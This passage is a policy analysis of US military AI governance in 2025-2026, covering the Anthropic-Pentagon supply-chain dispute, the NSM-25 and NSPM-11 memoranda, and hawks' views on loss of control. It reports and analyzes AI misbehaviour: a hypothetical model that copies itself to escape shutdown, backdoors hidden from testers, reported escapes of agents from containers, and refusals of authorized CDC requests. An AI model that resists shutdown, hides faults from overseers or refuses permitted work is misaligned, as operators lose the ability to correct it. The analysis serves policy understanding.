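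Michael set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and that the model could contain hidden biases or back doors. He also accused the company of wanting an "approval role" in military operations. He later traced this accusation to a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate, his complaint was reasonable, because commanders don't want to have to call a software company during an attack.

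His other example is weaker. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president. But the company did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to it.

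Nguyen thinks the fight was about who controls a deployed system and what it may lawfully do. Neither question is about whether the system obeys. The June memorandum settled the first question in the government's favor. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memorandum bars companies from disabling deployed models without approval.

The dispute also divided people who work on defense and China. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former military service secretaries, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, and Michael Sobolik, a China hawk. A senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed for the government. The briefs show that people can put military strength first without accepting the Pentagon's idea of control, though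 a brief in a contracting case is not a position on misaligned AGI.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Procurement law, section 3252 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
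| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: the designation is unlawful | September 25, 2026: the designation is lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Does the company's motive matter? | Yes | No |

In San Francisco, Lin ruled that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them, had denied it a fair process, and had misused a law meant to counter covert sabotage. By then the government had changed its case. Michael told the court on March 17 that Anthropic would probably alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions. Anthropic had shown, without being contradicted, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems, and can't see what the military asks it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier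 than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency was already deploying it. Lin added that the Pentagon could buy AI from anyone it liked. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made a similar point to the appeals court in Washington, arguing that if the government didn't like Claude, it could simply not buy it.

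The majority in Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, thought the 2018 law gave Hegseth more discretion. They accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining a military operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate deception, which doesn't describe a company openly enforcing its contract, and she warned that the next vendor would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

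The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, and the government likewise called the designations "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The judges disagreed about free speech. Lin found that officials were punishing Anthropic for its views, but the majority found that they had excluded it for refusing a contract term.

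Lin was more convincing about motives, because officials who truly feared a saboteur would hardly be close to signing a contract with it. But the majority had a good point about the technology, since a developer influences every new version of its model, even if its intentions are honorable.

The designation under the 2018 law still lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

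As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would. The court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words show that Congress had other threats in mind.

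### Is a developer's influence a safeguard or a danger?

Lin's order describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, monitoring software can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and customers agree to a usage policy. In the version for national security agencies, the monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, and the company has no technical means of enforcing the policy. Training is therefore the only layer that can change what Claude does on a military network.

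Alignment researchers value a developer's ability to train a model's behavior, because the developer is the one who knows how to retrain a model that tends to exceed its instructions. Michael saw the same ability as a reason to exclude Anthropic, because a company that can train a model to be careful can also train it to refuse orders, or to fail at a moment the company chooses. When Anthropic said it had no kill switch, the appeals court's majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior in each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber".

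Hawks and alignment researchers mostly agree about what a developer can do, but they differ about whom to distrust. Suppose a developer trained the next version of a model to ask a human before choosing a target. A researcher would see this as a check on a machine that might be wrong, while a commander under missile attack would see it as a delay that a company had built into the weapon. This is the always/never dilemma again, except that a private company now has a say in how to settle it.

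A minor episode from 2025 supports each side's view in part. The commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so safeguards blocked an authorized user, much as the Pentagon feared. But Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem, which it could do only because it could still influence how the model behaved. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the result.

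Michael warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Anthropic's evidence was that a deployed model is static and that the company must train a new one to replace it. This largely addresses the worry about secret updates but not the worry about misalignment, because a model whose weights never change can still do something unexpected in a situation that nobody tested. Freezing the model would also delay any repair.

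The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, and Lin noted that nothing in the government's record explained why that wasn't enough. The government's lawyers could have argued from alignment research that testing helps but can't rule out every hidden fault, since a planted fault might stay hidden if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

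That would have been a stronger argument than distrust of Anthropic, but it would apply equally to the companies replacing Anthropic and to faults that nobody planted. The government had conceded that all these models are black boxes, so the natural next step was to ask every vendor for better evidence. In court, officials instead treated the danger as a question of one vendor's loyalty. They described something close to misalignment, a model that might stop working or turn against its users, but assumed that a person would cause it.

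### Renaming the safety institutes

In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, which they had set up after Britain held the first global summit on AI safety in 2023. In February Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or free speech. In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained about censorship and regulation, and told the center to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

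China, by contrast, introduced its AI Safety and Development Institute in Paris that same February, according to the Cairo Review. Chinese officials have less need to choose between the two terms, because *anquan* means both safety and security.

The best argument for the change is that people who dismiss "safety" take "security" seriously. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy has a section on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". An official who thinks that way is more likely to read a report on whether a model sabotages its users' work if a security institute publishes it. The new name may also have kept the British institute out of arguments about offensive speech, which have little to do with whether anyone can stop an AGI.

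The argument against the "security" framing is that it can leave out loss of control. "Security" suggests an enemy, such as a spy, a terrorist or a disloyal supplier, but a misaligned model may act without anyone directing it. An institute that looks for attackers could carefully test whether a model helps people build weapons and never test whether the model follows instructions.

This hasn't happened in Britain. A few months after the renaming, the AI Security Institute began funding outside research on alignment, and its 2026 tests covered sabotage by models and how well people can monitor them. The American center has given such questions less attention, but the new name doesn't fully explain this. The Cairo Review's account of the institutes' first 18 months also emphasizes weapons and cyber operations, so loss of control wasn't their main subject under the older name either. Lutnick's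 instruction to study demonstrable risks probably matters more than what he called the center, because nobody can safely demonstrate the most serious kind of loss of control in advance.

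## Two presidential memoranda on military AI and what they say about safety

Joe Biden and Donald Trump gave American security agencies very different orders about AI. Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on October 24, 2024, twelve days before the election that returned Trump to office. Trump replaced it on June 5, 2026 with NSPM-11, which limits a vendor's power over military AI. Such memoranda bind the executive branch but not Congress or private companies, and a later president can cancel them.

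Both presidents wanted the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Neither memorandum mentions AGI, misalignment or loss of control. They use terms such as "system autonomy" and "steerability" when they discuss AI that might not obey. Neither names China, although the "strategic competitors" in both presumably include it.

### Biden's aims and the tests he ordered

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) set three aims for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to work with allies on international rules for the technology.

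Biden's memorandum contains much that a hawk could support. He made attracting skilled foreigners a national security priority, told his staff to help speed up permits for data centers and power plants, and ordered a review of how well intelligence agencies detect foreign spying on American AI. He warned that the country risked losing ground to competitors if the government didn't act "with responsible speed".

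He also ordered a testing program, which he divided among several agencies.

| Who tests | What they look for | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department | Help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons; "system autonomy" | Two frontier models within 180 days |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Help with cyberattacks (classified) | Ability to test within 120 days |
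| Energy Department | Nuclear and radiological risks (classified and unclassified) | Ability to test within 120 days |
| Energy Department, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Chemical and biological threats (classified) | A plan within 210 days |

The AI Safety Institute was to be the government's main contact with AI companies and, if the companies agreed, to test their models before release. If its staff found that a model could seriously harm public safety, they would tell the developer and recommend a fix, but they could not block the release. They also had to report to the president within 270 days, and every year after that, on what they had found and whether their testing methods were adequate.

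Biden left office 88 days after signing NSM-25, before any of these deadlines. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office but left NSM-25 formally in force for more than 16 months, so Trump's appointees inherited nearly all of the work.

### Where NSM-25 deals with autonomy

"System autonomy" appears once, in the list of risks the AI Safety Institute would test for. A later, more specific paragraph required the institute to assess whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether they could automate the development and deployment of other models with dangerous abilities.

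The first of these could describe an AI that turns on its operators, but it also fits a hacking program that runs unattended and does what a criminal wants. The second is closer to loss of control, because people would struggle to shut down a model that could build and launch others.

Both are tests of what a model can do. Alignment researchers also want to know what it tends to do. Testers can check whether a model is able to copy itself to another computer by asking it to try, but to see whether it tends to, they have to give it a job that copying itself would make easier and watch what it does without mentioning copying. The British institute's sabotage tests were of this second kind. Starting with ability made sense in 2024, because a model that can't copy itself is safe in that respect whatever its tendencies. Once models have the ability, though, safety depends on their tendencies,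 and Biden didn't specifically ask anyone to measure those. The American institute could have added such tests itself, since he let it look for other risks it identified.

Elsewhere in NSM-25, misuse gets much more attention than autonomy. Biden listed five topics on which the AI Safety Institute should advise developers, including measuring the risk of weapons and cyberattacks, dealing with harassment and impersonation, and preventing misuse, but autonomy wasn't one of them. The NSA's classified tests would measure how far AI could speed up cyberattacks "if misused". No agency had to run a classified test of autonomy, although the ability to break into networks would be what made an escaped model most dangerous.

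Biden also listed nine risks for agencies to manage in their own use of AI, including discrimination, leaked data, poor performance and operators who don't understand a system's limits. The list doesn't include an AI that pursues its own aims. An official could count that under "risks to physical safety", but nothing in the list would prompt them to.

The drafters knew that AI could go wrong by itself. They wrote that harm could occur "even without malicious intent", and their definition of AI safety covers "unintended behavior". They told the Pentagon, the NSA and six other agencies to prioritize research on AI safety, and suggested interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as one subject. Interpretability is alignment work, but the order had no deadline, and agencies could satisfy it by studying how to label fake videos instead.

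### The framework and the nuclear rule

Biden put most of the rules for the government's own AI in a companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security, which the White House published the same day. It banned agencies from some risky uses and required precautions for the others, which it called "high-impact."

Most of the prohibitions protected people's rights. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Others concerned war: no one could rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, for instance, unless experts had rigorously tested the system and trained people oversaw it.

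The nuclear rule, also on this list, barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from the loop in actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extended the rule beyond the launch itself. Using AI to analyze radar data and tell the president, with no human check, that missiles were on the way would also have broken it.

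A use of AI was high-impact if its output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously affect safety, rights or national security. Biden required agencies to weigh the risks of such uses, test the systems, train the people who oversaw them and keep monitoring the results. Each agency had to have a chief AI officer and inventory its high-impact systems every year. Agencies could waive the precautions when a critical mission required it.

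One high-impact use was malicious software that lets an AI rewrite code or spread from computer to computer without human oversight, which is close to what alignment researchers fear. The drafters had therefore thought about self-spreading AI as a weapon, and they chose to allow it with precautions rather than ban it.

### Trump's four pillars

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is much shorter. Trump justified it by accusing earlier administrations of "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the military's use of AI, and he promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

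Trump organized the policy under four pillars, including adoption, adaptation and accountability. Adoption means removing unnecessary barriers and giving national security staff the most advanced models "without delay". Adaptation means adjusting commercial and open-source AI for government work, or building it in-house when nothing suitable is for sale. Accountability means holding commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting privacy and free speech.

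"Assurance" is the pillar relevant to loss of control. Agencies must ensure that all AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the White House defined each of these words. A reliable system performs as required without failing. A robust one keeps working in varied conditions, including some its designers didn't plan for. People can watch what a controllable system does and "take corrective action as needed".

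Steerability is the surprising one. It means being able to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives it has been given. An alignment researcher could have written that definition, and nothing in NSM-25 is as close to the language of alignment research. At least on paper, a president who wanted to speed up military AI also asked for it to have the right internal objectives.

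Trump required only that systems be *designed* to be steerable. A company can show that it tried to train a model to pursue the right objectives, but it can't yet prove that it succeeded. Trump set no standard of proof and didn't name an official who could reject a system that fell short.

The White House was stricter with vendors. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to block, disable, degrade or materially change a system that Americans depend on for their missions without the government's knowledge and approval. The words about knowledge and approval might apply only to changes, in which case a vendor couldn't have an off switch at all, even one it promised to use only when asked. On either reading, a vendor's promise not to interfere isn't enough, because the rule covers what the vendor is able to do.

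Trump also told the Pentagon and other agencies to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that "repeatedly" act against the four pillars. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense read the rule as aimed at Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon, and the exception as leaving room for the NSA to keep using the company's Mythos model. In principle, an agency could also drop a company for repeatedly selling it AI that nobody could control, because assurance is one of the pillars.

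### Who tests, who can stop a system, and what counts as failure

The table compares what the two presidents ordered.

| | NSM-25 (Biden, 2024) | NSPM-11 (Trump, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests frontier models before public release? | The AI Safety Institute, if developers agree | Not covered |
| Who tests AI for military and intelligence use? | The agency that wants to use it | The agencies, using standard methods from the Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence |
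| Who can stop a system? | No official named | Its government operators; a vendor can't do so on its own |
| What counts as something going wrong? | Misuse, failures, accidents and "unintended behavior" | Lost performance or lost data, whether from malfunctions or attacks |
| What happens to a company that breaks the rules? | No penalty | It loses its contracts, unless an agency head grants an exception |

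In the earlier example, security staff told a model to search for weaknesses in friendly networks, and the model copied itself to outside machines to avoid a shutdown.

Under NSM-25, the AI Safety Institute might have found before release that the model could copy itself. The institute would have told the developer, who could have released the model anyway. An agency that wanted to use the model would then have run its own tests without the institute's involvement.

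Under NSPM-11, civilians might not have tested the model, but the agency would have had to make sure it was designed to be controllable. When the model ignored the shutdown order, the operators would have been responsible for corrective action. They would probably have wanted to call the developer, whose engineers know the model best. Those engineers could have advised them, but could not have changed or disabled the agency's copy without the government's approval.

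Officials could solve this by agreeing in advance on how a developer may help in an emergency, which the looser reading of the vendor rule allows, but Trump didn't ask anyone to write an emergency procedure. Officials have a good reason to distrust remote off switches, because an enemy could hijack them.

NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from a loss of performance or data in an AI system, including technical malfunctions and attacks. The unclassified text never uses the term again and doesn't assign the work to anyone. The drafters may have cut the order that used the term, or moved it to the classified annex.

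The definition also fits misalignment badly. A model that copies itself to finish a job may be performing better than before, so its operators would see no drop in performance and no missing data. They could still call its behavior a malfunction, or say that it hadn't performed "as required", but Biden's phrase "unintended behavior" covers the case more directly.

### Did Trump bring assurance in-house or remove safeguards?

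Nguyen and Horowitz think Trump moved assurance inside the government. Testing shifts from a civilian institute that depended on developers to volunteer to the agencies that use the AI, which make assurance a term of their contracts. This could make testing stronger. A developer can turn down a voluntary test, but the Pentagon can refuse to buy a model it isn't allowed to examine. Military testers can also try a model on secret networks and in realistic missions that a civilian institute would never see.

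By October 3, 2026, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence were supposed to submit standard testing methods to the White House, along with a joint strategy on AI risk written with the NSA. The strategy's stated purpose is to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems. These are the three traditional goals of computer security, and a model that meets them can still pursue the wrong aim.

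The change is smaller than it sounds, because agencies already tested the AI they used. Biden had explicitly kept the AI Safety Institute out of evaluating AI for national security use. The change ended the presidential order for civilian experts to look for dangerous autonomy in models that anyone could soon buy. The institute still exists under its new name and can continue these tests, but NSM-25 no longer requires them.

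In-house testers also lack the independence of Sandia's engineers, who didn't work for the Air Force generals they argued with. Under NSPM-11, the officials who judge whether a model is controllable work for agencies ordered to adopt it without delay. They may do the job honestly, but nobody outside has the standing to challenge their judgment. Nguyen and Horowitz consider it unresolved who decides what is acceptable.

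The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump removed safeguards, and it dismisses the memorandum's promises on constitutional rights as "lip service". Small Wars Journal is more measured, noting that Trump kept the language about human accountability and civil liberties but dropped several layers of review before deployment. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the same changes as giving troops the best AI while ensuring responsible use.

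Trump rescinded NSM-25 along with its "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework, so EPIC has a strong case. The bans on certain uses, the yearly inventories and the whistleblower protections lost their basis. So did the nuclear rule, although the 2025 defense law still calls for a human in the loop.

Some of the precautions may return. Trump ordered a new governance policy for national security AI and wanted it to match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. His budget office wrote those rules in 2025, and they still require agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to make sure humans can intervene.

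However, most of the safeguards Trump removed protected people from the government's use of AI and would have done little to stop an AI that ignored the government. EPIC is therefore more convincing about surveillance than about loss of control, against which Biden had set few safeguards. The in-house view is right about where the responsibility now lies, but it depends on testing methods that the agencies still had to write when Trump signed the memorandum.

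### The autonomous weapons directive

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current one dates from January 2023.

One purpose of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is to make failures less likely and less harmful. Weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. Operators must be able to switch off a system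 that behaves in unintended ways.

Even people in the Pentagon get this policy wrong. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defense official who says a human is always in the loop under the directive. An Army colonel made a similar claim in 2021. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the colonel was "simply wrong". Under the directive, the appropriate level of human judgment is sometimes a decision, made beforehand, to let the weapon choose its targets within set limits. An official who believes a human approves every shot will worry too little about whether the weapon stays within those limits.

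Trump wanted the new version to ensure the "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". Taken literally, this requires the AI itself to respect the chain of command, which a misaligned system would not do. The drafters were probably thinking of vendors that want a say in military operations.

The order worried some people and encouraged others. A week after Trump signed it, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the danger of a hasty rewrite. He asked how Hegseth would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less room for human judgment. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned its clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change how America uses AI in war. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous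 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions without starting over.

Trump also ordered a yearly review of the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the policy had never had a fixed schedule for revision. Yearly reviews suit a technology that changes this fast, and they would give officials a regular chance to add rules on disobedient AI or loosen the existing rules.

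The new version was due on September 3. In late September the government still had not published it, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Chinese news agency report on a Washington Post story. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published it since. The new governance policy, a plan for computing facilities and a classified annex were also due on September 3. The public wouldn't see the annex even if it were finished.

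The same report contains a clue about what the administration wants. On the last day of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that month, American and Russian diplomats pushed to delete several safeguards from the draft. One would have required weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and another would have had humans review the targets an AI picked before a strike. The Washington Post noted that parts of the 2023 directive resemble the deleted passages.

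The government struck the word "reliable" from an international text in September, even though it had demanded reliable AI from its suppliers in June. But the deletions are weak evidence of what the new directive will contain, because diplomats often reject international obligations to do things their country does voluntarily.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is moving ahead with autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that calls for a new command to start operating by October 1, 2027. The command is supposed to "rapidly build and sustain" large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. Its organizers have dates for choosing a commander and consulting Congress, and they will work under the 2023 rules until Hegseth replaces those rules.

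### How far each document engages with loss of control

NSM-25 reaches "assigned task" on the four-level scale because Biden gave a named institute 180 days to test at least two models for abilities that include acting autonomously and building other dangerous models. The task is specific enough that someone could check whether the institute did it. Developers could refuse the tests or ignore the results, so the task isn't a binding limit. The framework's nuclear rule was binding, but it restricted AI in only one kind of decision.

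NSPM-11 is harder to classify. It defines steerability in terms of a system's objectives and tells agencies to prioritize research on steerability and controllability, though a skeptic could call it silent on misaligned AI because it never describes an AI acting against its operators and "controllable" can also describe ordinary machines. The research priority is an assigned task, like Biden's, but a weaker one because it has no deadline and no particular agency has to do it. NSPM-11 also requires all adopted AI to be designed to be controllable, but it is unclear who would enforce that requirement. The rule on vendors carries real penalties, but it limits companies rather than AI.

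These levels apply only to the memoranda, not to the two presidents' other actions. A later section covers one of those, an executive order on AI that Trump signed three days before NSPM-11.

The two memoranda also leave different gaps. Biden's testers would have checked commercial models for dangerous autonomy but had no authority over the models the military used. Trump's memorandum set a standard of control only for the military's models. An AGI could start out in a company's data center and end up on a military network, and neither memorandum covers it in both places.

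The 2023 directive comes closest of these documents to a binding limit on weapons that fail to follow orders, since it requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before use. But the Department of Defense exempted autonomous cyber capabilities, so the AGI that hawks most often describe, one that could disable an enemy's networks in a single attack, would not need that approval.

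## Hawks who want to win the race and also fear losing control

Trump's drafters wanted both an AI advantage and AI that people can control, but they didn't ask for a plan in case the two conflict. A few hawks have written about that conflict. They want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they also think whoever builds superintelligence might lose control of it. Most of them propose that the United States get far enough ahead to be able to slow down.

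### Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead"

Before he published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on a team at OpenAI that studied how to control AI much smarter than people. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he makes his case for racing. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American lead over Iraq in 1991, when a coalition with much better technology won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people. He thinks swarms of tiny drones and better sensors could find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons. James Fearon doubts that they could.

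Aschenbrenner fears that China will reach AGI first and that its leaders will use obedient robot police to make their rule permanent. He also fears new weapons of mass death, which he calls the greatest existential risk from AGI "on the historical view". He worries separately about losing control of AI. In the essay's chapter summaries, he describes reliably controlling AI much smarter than people as "an unsolved technical problem". He thinks the problem is solvable, but that things could easily go wrong during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems.

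He wants the AI companies to guard their secrets against Chinese spies, build their data centers in America and work with the military. He would also give up some time for safety, because he thinks the United States might have to delay for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move a large share of its computing power from making AI more capable to aligning it. A two-year lead would allow this, but with a lead of only two months, he writes, "we have no margin at all for safety".

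He wouldn't give up the race itself. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because either country could secretly restart work and pull ahead within months. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that America would win. Under that deal, China would accept safety rules, and the United States would stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits.

### Amodei's chip controls and mandatory tests

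Dario Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, but on China he is one of the most hawkish executives in AI. In January 2025 he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued in the Wall Street Journal for tighter controls on chip exports. Later that month, after DeepSeek's success, Amodei wrote that if China couldn't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a while. He thought they might turn that lead into a "durable advantage".

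His company has lobbied for the same policy. Chhabra (2025) told senators on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic had also stopped serving companies with majority owners in China, wherever those companies operate. It lost customers as a result, but its aim was to compete with China, not to prevent loss of control.

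Amodei set out his fears in a 19,000-word essay in January 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, they include AI seizing power for itself, autocracies using it for repression, and individuals building biological weapons. He wants democracies to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies and carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe. He hopes to do both with chip controls, which would slow China down for a few years. Democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully.

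Amodei has also rejected the argument that state safety regulation would give China the lead in AI. While defending California's SB 53, he replied that selling China chips was the bigger danger. The law makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

In June 2026 Amodei asked for much more. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares governments to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wants the government to have the legal power to block dangerous deployments, along with mandatory testing for several risks, including loss of control. Axios expected rivals to accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford tests that a small one can't.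 But he was also offering a real concession, because the rules would let officials stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

### The America First Policy Institute

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, came to the subject later. Its *America First AI Agenda* (2025) rejects both heavy regulation and "blind optimism", meaning speeding AI up without any guardrails. Most of the harms it lists are social, such as pornographic chatbots that reach children. But it also recommends funding research on making AI in high-security settings "reliably and robustly follow commander intent". This is close enough to alignment research that alignment researchers could apply for the money with few changes beyond vocabulary.

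In April 2026 AFPI's director of AI policy told the House select committee on China that he worried most about Chinese companies copying American models by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers (Mahmood, 2026, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). Anthropic had traced more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Mahmood also warned that Chinese agents could turn an American model into a "sleeper agent" through methods such as planting malicious documents in its training data. Researchers had found that as few as 250 such documents could create a hidden trigger in a model with 13 billion parameters.

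Mahmood adds that training meant to remove a hidden trigger sometimes teaches the model to conceal it instead. That finding comes from alignment research, and it applies no matter who planted the trigger. If safety training can't reliably remove bad behavior that Beijing planted, it may not remove bad behavior that arose by accident either. Mahmood doesn't draw that conclusion because, like the officials who fought Anthropic, he assumes that an enemy would be behind any bad behavior.

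His remedies fit that assumption. He suggests creating a task force against distillation, having the National Security Agency lead mock attacks on AI companies, and protecting employees who report security flaws. His strictest proposal would let the Pentagon set minimum security standards for every large American developer, whether or not it sells to the military. These standards would be binding, but they would address theft and sabotage rather than loss of control.

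The report behind the testimony, Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, is mostly about hiring and adoption. It notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has 20 to 30 full-time employees and has received $30 million in total, while Britain has committed over $330 million to its institute. It recommends giving the American center $50 million to $100 million a year. More staff could study loss of control, but the report doesn't list this among the center's core priorities. It discusses the security of AI agents as a reason agencies are slow to adopt them.

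AFPI came closer to the subject in May. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, warns that as agents take on higher-stakes work, "the potential for large-scale malfunction grows". He also rejects "safetyism" and "doomerism". He wants the United States to be able to track and perhaps disable dangerous foreign AI projects, and to make adversaries prove by technical means that they aren't using AI to threaten Americans, though he doesn't offer them the same proof. A few days later, AFPI's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (2026) acknowledged that autonomy makes agents both useful and "hard to control", again while explaining why customers were hesitating.

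The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) page *AI and Emerging Technology* summarizes a September 2026 report that experimental agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke out of their makers' containers between April and August and attacked at least ten other companies. The agents were not acting on instructions from Chinese spies. Four days after the report, AFPI's AI chair called for winning the race and addressing legitimate security risks "through existing authorities". In August the institute had been a little more open to new rules. Its Wall Street Journal op-ed, *To Regulate AI, Follow the Cfius Model*, used the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks as a model. AFPI now treats loss of control over AI as something that has happened, but it has offered to give up very little speed to prevent it from happening again.

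### Beall's two races

Mark Beall worked on AI policy at the Pentagon before joining the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Beall (2025) told the House select committee that the United States was in two races with China. One is a familiar contest for economic and military advantage, which he wants to win through "deregulation and acceleration". The other is the race to superintelligence, which he says "cannot be won – only survived".

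He fears superintelligence from any country, but most of all from a hostile one. He said it could destroy power grids or create incurable viruses if it lacked guardrails or fell into the wrong hands. He would therefore talk to Beijing, but only about superintelligence, and perhaps sign a treaty if each side could verify what the other was doing. This means giving up the chance to be first, which neither Aschenbrenner nor AFPI would do.

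Beall's two races are hard to separate because the same chips, data centers and engineers serve both. The acceleration he wants in the commercial race therefore probably brings superintelligence closer. A treaty could in principle forbid only training above a certain scale, but Beall didn't tell the committee where he would draw the line, or what the United States should do if China refused to talk.

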